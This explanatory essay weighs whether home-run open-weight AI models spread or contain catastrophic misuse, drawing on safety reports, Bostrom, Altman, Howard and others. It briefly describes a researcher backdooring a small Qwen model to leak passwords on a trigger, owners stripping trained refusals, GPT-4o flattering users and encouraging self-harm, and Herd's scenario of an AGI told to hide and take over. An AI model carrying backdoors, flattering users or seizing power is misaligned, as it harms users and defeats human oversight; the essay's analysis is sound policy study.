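# Capable AI on home gaming PCs: does giving everyone their own system spread or contain catastrophic misuse?

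## What it means for everyone to run their own AI

Most people who use AI systems, such as chatbots or coding assistants, send their requests to a data centre, where the system runs on somebody else's computer. The alternative is to download a trained AI model and run it on one's own computer, with no further help from the company that built it. Hobbyists already do this on their gaming PCs.

AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen if very many people ran their own highly capable AI systems, each doing what its owner wanted without a developer's supervision. The danger they have in mind is deliberate, catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that disables a country's power supply. To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know what a person has when they "have" a model, what its developer gives up by handing it over, and whose wishes the model then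 serves.

### Weights, and who can run them

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes how training sets these weights. The developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and whenever the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

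Running the finished model, which specialists call inference, costs far less than training it. The model turns the user's text into an answer without changing its weights. Training is a large one-time expense that produces a file, a very long list of numbers that people can copy like any other file. Someone who could never afford to train a model can still run one if she can get the file and her computer is powerful enough.

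The developer decides whether she can get the file. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and stop it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if running them takes a large computer. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most of their developers publish neither the training code nor the training data. Weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025, but a thief would be in much the same position as a downloader, and might have a more capable model.

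A home-runnable model is an open-weight model that runs at a useful speed on one consumer gaming PC, and many open-weight models do not.

GLM-5.2 is an example of an open-weight model far too large for a gaming PC. The Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that it takes up 1.51 terabytes and has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2*, lists about 753 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, nearly all of which are weights. (The company's code repository, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion.) CAISI's testers downloaded the model from the model-sharing site Hugging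 Face, as anyone can, but ran it on servers with data-centre chips, even though they had chosen a version that stores the numbers at lower precision to save space.

An individual can run the model by renting chips like these by the hour, but the rental company knows who is paying and can end the contract. With a home PC, she doesn't need that company either.

Models that run on home PCs are smaller and somewhat behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, at under $2,500, could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

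In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag for open-weight models of any size at 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model on that measure. This estimate is of little use for judging gaming PCs because it isn't limited to models that can run on them. Most of the published evidence on misuse has the same limitation. It covers models that anyone can download, so readers have to check each time whether anyone could run them at home.

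### One owner, disconnected

Suppose that a woman downloads a home-runnable model, checks that it answers her questions, and unplugs her PC from the internet.

If she had used a closed model, she would have been using both its weights and the system around them. Bengio and colleagues separate the model from this system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and build others into the surrounding system, such as filters that scan inputs and outputs. Her download includes the trained refusals, though owners can remove them. The filters will run on her PC only if the developer supplied them and she switches them on.

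Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go through the controls that a developer has over a closed model and lacks over a published one. On the disconnected PC, the company that made the model can no longer

- block a request or an answer with a filter, since the owner can turn any filter off;
- monitor use, and so notice that a series of harmless-looking questions is heading somewhere bad;
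- check who its user is, enforce its rules of use or ban her;
- patch a fault that somebody discovers later;
- withdraw the model.

Monitoring is the control most directly relevant to preventing catastrophe. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in October 2026, began with the revelation a month earlier that someone had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons work. Closed models do not prevent every such attempt, but requests to them pass through a company's servers, so the company has a chance to find the misuse and shut the account. If the same conversation takes place on an offline PC, nobody else can detect it.

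Being able to patch or withdraw a model matters even when nobody intends harm. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell businesses in joint guidance that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

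Hosting sites can still take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a determined one will look for a copy elsewhere. Researchers also cannot easily track how far a published model has spread or what people do with it. This is probably one reason the argument over home systems relies so much on laboratory tests and on reasoning from other technologies.

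The owner gains a good deal. Her medical questions, accounts and half-written novel stay on her own machine. The model will work next year as it does today, even if the company changes its prices or policies, or closes. She can also modify it. Bengio and colleagues mention people who have adapted open-weight models to minority languages that the big developers neglect, or to legal drafting and writing medical notes. These are ordinary uses, and any proposal to restrict open-weight models has to account for what such people would lose.

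She has also taken on work that the provider would otherwise have done, such as checking that the file is the one the developer published. In an experiment reported by Help Net Security, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the altered model was run through a coding tool, it handed over the project's passwords and keys once its trigger appeared. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature first, because behavioural tests cannot establish where a file came from.

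Disconnecting a PC from the internet limits what its AI can do directly. It cannot break into a hospital's network, for example. But it can still explain, plan and write code, and the owner can copy the results to a memory stick or reconnect the PC. Reconnecting does not restore any of the developer's controls. The lack of developer oversight therefore matters more to the argument about misuse than whether the PC is online.

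### Aligned to whom

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. In casual talk, people often leave this out and call an AI "aligned" when they simply mean it is good. The difference between being good and being aligned with a particular person or group is central to the question of home systems.

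An individually aligned system reliably does what its user intends, regardless of what other people want. A system aligned to a developer's rules serves its user only within limits the company sets, and refuses some requests even from people with excellent reasons for making them. A system aligned to society's interests would also give weight to the interests of people outside the conversation.

A man might ask his AI system to search the web for his former wife's new address, either to send on a box of her letters or to hurt her. An individually aligned system would find the address in both cases. It would be working correctly each time, because it is designed to do what its owner wants, so its safety depends entirely on his aims. A system bound by a developer's rules might refuse, which would protect her if he meant harm but frustrate him if he only wanted to return the letters. A system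 aligned to society's interests would have to weigh her safety against his convenience, and to do that well it would need information about his motive.

A request often doesn't reveal what the user intends. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose, the model refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that were not openly malicious, which involved building working exploits, or programs that use a software flaw to seize control. The model never refused these. Security professionals also write exploits, to show that a flaw is serious, so a rule against all such work would stop them as well as criminals.

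Obedience does remove a different danger, that a system will make serious mistakes or escape human control. Bengio and colleagues classify those cases as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. The scenario of universal home AI assumes that the systems work as their owners intend, so the remaining question is what the owners would do with them. How well real downloaded models fit that assumption is an empirical question.

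### The question and four answers

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or society-wide damage, chiefly through biological or cyber attacks. The term excludes the scams, blackmail and faked intimate images that Bengio and colleagues document, though these also cause real harm.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, including existing models. If a library book gives the same help, the marginal risk is small. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead over time, because each release may add an acceptable amount of risk to the existing level while the total grows large.

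The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent the attack. A model that finds software flaws could shift the balance towards either side, depending on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the flaws it finds. The balance may differ between computer networks and disease.

Now suppose that very many people own capable, individually aligned systems, and that no developer can see or stop what they do. Does catastrophic misuse become less likely, or more? The main answers are these:

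- Wide distribution contains misuse, because well-meaning owners far outnumber malicious ones and can use equal tools to hold them in check.
- Wide distribution spreads misuse, because among millions of owners a single success may be enough.
- Wide distribution will come whether or not anyone wants it, so society should build its defences during the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.
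- Some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, so somebody must test for them before release and hold back, or never build, the models that have them.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for a combination of safeguards that are harder to remove, societies better able to withstand misuse, and shared standards for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. When they wrote, they saw no such standards, and each developer alone decided whether to release its model.

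## The case that wide distribution contains misuse

### OpenAI's case in 2015

OpenAI originally justified itself partly with the idea that well-meaning owners of AI can restrain malicious ones. In OpenAI (2015), the 11 December announcement of the non-profit research company, its founders wrote that AI "should be an extension of individual human wills" and that they wanted to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. The press release originally included the condition "as is possible safely". Those words appear in the copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), posted the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them a day later. OpenAI's own page no longer includes "safely". The founders did not explain how to tell when wider distribution would stop being safe.

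That month the journalist Steven Levy interviewed OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Alexander's critical essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes their answers. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few, especially as extensions of individual human will. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that people already protect themselves against Dr. Evil, because most humans are good and together they can contain the bad ones. He expected AI to work the same way, with "many, many AIs" stopping the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nobody could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

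Altman compared two imagined worlds, neither of which matches 2026, when several rival companies run closed models that they can monitor. A reader could agree with him about the single dominant AI and still prefer half a dozen closed systems to millions of private ones. OpenAI has taken roughly that approach. It publishes some open-weight models, but Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that developers like OpenAI have concentrated on closed systems, which they sell to recover the cost of building AI.

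### The steps of the argument

Applied to home systems, Altman's reasoning goes like this:

1. Very few owners want to cause a catastrophe.
2. Everyone else has tools about as capable as theirs.
3. With those tools, people can detect an attack, block it, or repair the damage before it becomes catastrophic.
4. Therefore no single malicious owner, faulty system or seizure of control decides the outcome.

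Evidence could support or undermine the first three claims. The conclusion follows from them only if the defences work against every kind of attack that could be catastrophic.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes one of the fullest independent defences of this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He accepts that "Bad Guys" would use powerful open models, but argues that most people are not Bad Guys and that most would use the models "to create, and to protect". He compares giving everyone AI to giving everyone an education or the vote, which opponents resisted because they thought ordinary people were too wicked for freedom. He also cites sociologists' work on "elite panic", the mistaken belief among people in charge that the public will behave badly in a disaster.

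All this is reasonable evidence about how most people behave. It tells us little about the rare person who wants to kill thousands.

The assumption of comparable tools holds best if nobody has anything better than a gaming PC. Attackers and defenders can then download the same files and run them on similar graphics cards. In practice, some people can rent or buy far larger computers. George Hotz (geohot), a programmer who has long argued for personally owned AI, wrote in *a hope* (2022) that the world has a much better chance if individuals can train the best models, with everyone limited by the same data, than if "those with the largest computer win". He acknowledged that this was not yet the case, because training the largest models cost millions of dollars. The trend since then has been away from equality. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems keep growing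 and moving into larger data centres, whereas the computers of the 1970s were getting smaller and more widely distributed. Unequal computing power might still help defenders if they have more of it.

The most important claim is that people can use these tools to stop harm. Howard argues that an AI can only help someone misuse a piece of infrastructure if it can identify that infrastructure, so a defender's AI should be able to identify it too. His example is a benchtop DNA printer that turns out to be able to produce a dangerous pathogen. He admits that securing every such printer would be a big job, though a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. But because an attacker needs only one unsecured printer, defenders who find the weakness still have to fix it in nearly all of them, which takes time, money and the owners' cooperation.

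The argument also assumes that good owners will use their systems for defence. An individually aligned system won't look for attackers unless its owner wants it to. Someone who uses hers to do her accounts and write a novel is harmless, but she isn't protecting anyone else. That work falls to people with a reason to do it, such as network administrators, the maintainers of widely used software, and public health laboratories. Howard's own example also involves specialists. He asks readers how much safer they would feel if the world's top academics in cyber-security, bioweapons and social engineering could use AI to study threats, and everyone could use the results. So the number of decent owners probably matters less than Altman's answer suggests. The number of people working on defence, how fast they can act, and whether their tools are as good as the attackers' matter more.

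A company could try to give those people special access to a closed model and keep it from everyone else. Advocates of wide distribution object that this would give the company too much power.

### Concentrated power as a catastrophe of its own

Howard opposes proposals to license the development of frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, even a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore end up allowing the public only a restricted service, while people inside the companies keep full use of the model. Anyone who cares about money or power then has a strong motive to get inside those companies, to steal the weights through blackmail or bribery, or to spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought training a model would cost. He concludes that the technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. He adds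 that a licensing rule could not be enforced without surveillance of personal computers, because people can link ordinary gaming machines over the internet to train a model together.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that ordinary people have bargaining power because governments and companies currently need them to sustain their own power. A state, for example, cannot have an economy or an army without its citizens. If AI could do nearly all of people's work, powerful actors would lose their incentive to invest in them, much as some resource-rich states neglect citizens whose labour they don't need to tax. Drago and Laine think that today's power structures could then become permanent.

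Drago and Laine argue that fear of misuse makes it more likely that a few people will control AI. A large AI-enabled attack would bring demands to restrict the technology to a few hands, and governments tend to keep the powers they acquire in a crisis. Drago and Laine cite PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems but concedes that centralising AI might create "a single point of failure". They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of how far prevention could go, with everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and officials responding to any sign that the wearer was preparing a catastrophe.

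Drago and Laine's remedy includes spreading AI widely, in a way that comes close to the home-PC scenario. They want to align AI directly to individual users in the long term, and they hope eventually for "a GPU in every home" (a GPU is the main chip in a graphics card). They recognise that good GPUs are still very expensive and that data centres run models more cheaply by pooling many users' requests. For now, they suggest, people could rent data-centre chips with technical guarantees of privacy. If those guarantees worked, the operator could not see misuse, and the customer would have the privacy of a home PC with much more computing power.

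Drago and Laine don't rely on owners to police one another, though. They accept that powerful technology in many hands lets bad actors cause havoc, and the first part of their programme is to prevent that. Their proposals include checking who orders synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for spreading pathogens, and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Their position is more modest than Altman's and easier to defend, because they claim only that society can live with wide distribution if it builds good defences, many of which don't involve home AI. They come closer to Altman when they discuss AI that escapes human control. They argue that it would be harder for such a system to take over if the rest of the world also had capable AI, unless the system could improve itself extremely fast.

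Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also appeals to individual freedom in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that pursues their aims. He contrasts this with a central system that automates all valuable work while humanity lives on a dole. But he plans to deliver the assistants through Meta's products, using "massive infrastructure". Meta could therefore monitor an assistant or switch it off, even if it followed its user's wishes. He supports AI aligned with each user, but not necessarily AI that people run themselves.

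Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which was a change of emphasis. A year earlier, he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). He had also explained that Meta could afford it because, unlike its closed rivals, the company did not depend on selling access to models.

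Other advocates worry about more ordinary kinds of dependence. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot meaningfully inspect, adapt or control the services they use. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future*, complains that companies frequently withdraw model versions that people rely on. According to AI Productivity's summary of a later essay, Hotz argues that frontier companies centralise power however good their leaders' intentions, and calls for affordable hardware that lets people run models themselves. He has a commercial interest in such hardware. Howard describes him developing a machine for training AI at home that would draw as much power as an electric car charger.

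None of these arguments shows that home systems would stop a biological or cyber attack. They give a reason to accept some extra risk of attack to lower the risk of domination, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Having to choose between these risks may also be a false choice. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, worry that the debate is pushing people towards either a few dominant companies or powerful open models without adequate safety oversight. They would rather ask how to take safety seriously while keeping innovation decentralised. Unmonitored PCs are an extreme form of decentralisation. If universities, public bodies and many competing firms had capable models, power would be less concentrated even if most households had none.

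### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies led by NVIDIA and Microsoft made the case for open weights to American policymakers in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

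Most of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also make claims about safety. The first is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. Closed models can be a poor substitute if their developers' rules get in the way of legitimate security work. Hugging Face, one of the first signatories, had used open-weight models in its own defence. But defenders' need for good tools doesn't show that they gain more than attackers when everyone gets them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed that defenders would gain more. Forlini quotes him as saying that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true".

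The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Someone can breach or misuse a closed model, and it may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This is a fair criticism of a world with only a few providers, but home systems would not automatically avoid the problem. Millions of PCs could easily run copies of the same few models, and a hidden fault in one model would then be on every PC that ran it. Owners would need models from different developers, as well as separate computers, to get the protection the signatories have in mind.

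Supporters of wide distribution also argue that it improves safety because outside researchers who have the weights can examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards without waiting for the developer's permission.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they don't discuss biological weapons or propose a test for when a model would be too dangerous to publish. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for fraud, which is frequent enough for regulators to learn from, but much less sense for an engineered epidemic, where the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic. The letter is also mostly about organisations such as startups,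 universities and hospitals, rather than people at home. These organisations can often run larger models than a gaming PC can and have staff to look after them.

The first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August and named OpenAI as a later signer. Microsoft's copy now lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, as well as Ollama and LM Studio, which make software for running models on personal computers. Anthropic is not on the list, although Amodei says he opposes a ban on open-weight models.

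The long list of signatories is weak evidence for the safety claims, because many of them stand to gain. Forlini points out that NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build services on other developers' models, benefit from cheaper ones. OpenAI may simply want to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights, and OpenAI and Google still keep their most capable models closed.

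### The precedent of open-source software

The July signatories and Howard both appeal to the history of open-source software, whose developers publish their code for anyone to read, change and share. Nearly every website now runs on an open-source web server, though Howard recalls that sceptics once thought the idea crazy. The security argument is that many people can look for flaws, so somebody is likely to find and fix a serious one.

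Part of this applies to AI. Anyone with a model's weights can test the model for as long as they like, retrain it, and measure what happens inside it as it runs. People with different expertise will try different things, and they can publish what they find even if it embarrasses the developer.

But researchers cannot read a model's weights as programmers read code. A programmer can find the line in a web server that checks a password and see that the check is wrong, whereas weights are billions of numbers with no such line. Researchers mostly learn what a model will do by running it, so they can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as ProjectDiscovery's backdoor in a small Qwen model. Volunteers also have fewer ways to contribute to an open-weight model, which usually arrives finished from one company, than to a web server, which they can write together from the beginning.

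Repair is a bigger problem for the analogy. When somebody finds a flaw in a web server, its maintainers issue a corrected version, and most users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. A developer can issue a corrected model too, but cannot change the copies people already have. Someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to install the new version, because the flaw is what lets him get that help. The people at risk are his potential victims, who have no control over his PC.

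Advocates answer the first difficulty by arguing that outsiders cannot read a closed model's weights either, and have fewer ways to test it, so openness still leaves them better informed. The best reply on repair draws on Howard's view that society should secure the uses of AI and the infrastructure it could threaten, since nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself. That would mean patching the web server or the DNA printer, and the July signatories likewise expect many teams with open models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Attackers could keep their old models, but they would find fewer targets with the old weaknesses.

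This is a good reply where defenders can make repairs quickly. Expert maintainers may fix their software within hours or days. But organisations with little technical expertise maintain many old programs, and Drago and Laine regard attacks on such code, especially where it controls physical infrastructure, as perhaps the biggest technical risk from AI hacking.

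## The case that wide distribution spreads misuse

People who think universal home AI would spread catastrophic misuse are mostly worried about attacks that must be prevented the first time. When criminals shut down one hospital's computers, patients may suffer badly, but society survives and other hospitals can learn to repair the same weakness. If one engineered disease could kill millions, it would not be enough for most owners to be decent, or for them to stop nearly everyone who wasn't.

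### The most careless owner

Scott Alexander made an early version of this argument in December 2015, within a week of OpenAI's announcement. He imagines a group of rich and clever people in 1920 who foresee nuclear weapons and fear that one country will monopolise them, because uranium is scarce. Their physicists then find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, though a mistake in building it will usually blow up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

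The parable illustrates an objection to Altman's argument that most people are good and would contain the few who are not. In it, the most careless household decides what happens to everybody, however good the others are.

Alexander was worried mainly about superintelligent AI that nobody could control, rather than people using obedient AI to kill. He joked that if Dr. Evil managed to use such a system, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because at least somebody would be in control of it. He feared that a careless developer would download a published design and switch it on while careful developers were still testing it. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he did take deliberate misuse seriously if an AI obeyed its user and could become more powerful than the US military before the government had time to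 respond.

Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a published design would not be enough to make an ordinary person dangerous. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware" build unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer.

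Hibbard and Sutskever were discussing people who build AI. Someone who downloads a model small enough to run at home doesn't have to build anything, so she is limited by how capable a model of that size can be.

### A world that cannot watch everyone

Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. He thinks governments could not have kept the secret for long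 or cleared the world of glass, and that many cities would have been destroyed.

His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their citizens and intervene reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
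- No global institution can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would act to destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case closest to home AI is what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

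The more harm a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still be catastrophic. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same team could spend the year making a disease that would kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. So a home AI system could be catastrophic even if it brought mass killing within reach of only small, determined groups. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

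Sceptics reply that advice is not enough. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which can be downloaded. Bostrom's own proposals would restrict access to materials and equipment. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it, and that some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Such controls would still work if every household had an expert AI system, but not if an attack needed only things as common as glass and batteries.

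Dario Amodei thinks biological attacks may be easier to carry out than to defend against. Anthropic published a statement by him on 27 July 2026, in response to the open letter organised by NVIDIA and Microsoft. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and his secondary concern includes cyber and biological attacks by people who misuse it. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons "with widely available materials", whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers have little control over them after release.

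Amodei says he worries about the biological danger, and he wants each model tested before release to see whether it adds to that danger. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accuse Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Anthropic's commercial interest does not affect how easily people can make a virus into a weapon.

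### How small chances add up

Suppose ten million people own capable home systems, and one owner in a million is willing to attempt a catastrophe. If all ten try, and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 10%. For *n* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

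| Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

If each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 65%. If defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, each attempt has a 1% chance and the overall risk falls to about 10%. Stopping nine in ten serious crimes would be a success for most police forces, but a 10% chance of catastrophe is still alarming. If the number of owners then grew to 100 million, there would be 100 attempts and the risk would rise to 63%, almost as high as it was without the defenders. Ten attempts a year for ten years would carry the same risk.

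These inputs are illustrative. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction regardless of any threatened punishment, but he bases this on judgement rather than a count of such people.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten attackers instead follow the same plan, it might either work for everyone, with a 10% chance, or fail for everyone. The chance of at least one success is then 10%, not 65%, but if the plan works, ten attacks succeed at once. The average number of successes is one either way. When a single success is catastrophic, the world is safer if the attackers all rely on the same plan.

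A shared defence has a similar effect. Suppose everybody relies on one system for screening DNA orders, which has a 90% chance of stopping all ten attackers and a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets them all through. The overall risk is about 6.5%, a little lower than with a defence that stops each attacker independently nine times in ten. But if the flaw exists, the risk is 65%, as if there were no screening. Several different defences would protect better, as long as they did not have the same flaw.

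Home systems that run copies of the same few models would share those models' flaws, and using different companies' models might not fully solve this. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies share training techniques, so their systems may fail in the same way. Amodei was discussing AI that goes wrong by itself, but well-meaning owners' systems could also all miss the same kind of attack.

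The formula also leaves out that attackers and defenders would learn from each other's results. Bostrom expects that after one attack on a city, more people would think of attacking one themselves. But a failed attempt can show defenders a weakness in time to repair it.

Those who think the danger is exaggerated can dispute the number of attempts. Very few people want to kill on this scale, and fewer still have the persistence to carry out a long plan. If only one owner in 100 million would make a serious attempt, ten million owners would make 0.1 attempts on average. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the risk of a successful attack would be about 1%.

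Past attacks are an uncertain guide to that number. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated. But he thinks most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that the unskilled ones might gain most from AI. If so, a lack of knowledge may have stopped some people from attempting mass murder. Still, a disturbed person may struggle to follow a year-long plan, even with expert advice.

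A modest fall in the number of would-be attackers might not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be or how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. In the example above, going from ten attempts to five would lower the risk substantially, from 65% to 41%. But if a thousand people were going to try, stopping half of them would still leave at least one success almost certain.

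How much of this risk home systems add depends on how likely the attackers are to succeed without AI. If each of the ten attackers would have had a 9% chance without AI and has a 10% chance with it, the risk that at least one succeeds rises from 61% to 65%. If each would have had a 1% chance without it, the risk rises from 10% to 65%. In the first case, keeping capable models off home PCs would leave most of the danger in place. Deciding which case is closer to the truth requires evidence about how much models help people who already have textbooks, search engines and earlier models.

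### What solving alignment would change

Better alignment would not remove this danger, because a system aligned with its user's values would also help users who want to kill. Matuschak observes in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values can still create a horrific bioweapon.

An aligned model may even help the murderer more than today's systems would, because a model that misunderstands instructions, invents facts or abandons long tasks is less useful to him. Researchers who fix these faults to help the doctor also fix them for the murderer. Greater reliability could therefore raise each attacker's chance of success even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Matuschak concludes that alignment alone could prevent misuse only if someone with good values kept complete control of the AI, and he thinks it would be hard to stop AI from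 spreading to others.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expects developers to make AGI that follows orders, because people in charge like power and because obedience looks easier to achieve than good values. He calls this kind of obedience "personal intent alignment" in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*. He argues that more and more people will have a system that can improve itself unless somebody forcibly prevents other groups from building AGI, which he thinks would be risky or bloody. Sooner or later, one of these people will tell their system to hide, grow stronger and take over.

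Herd compares the result to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each player gains by betraying the others. When the game repeats, players can punish betrayal in the next round, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate. Herd thinks there may be no next round with AGI, since whoever attacks first will probably win. The people most willing to attack first are unlikely to be the kindest. A commenter on his essay argues that ethical people tend to avoid plans that risk mass destruction, while someone more selfish has less trouble giving the order.

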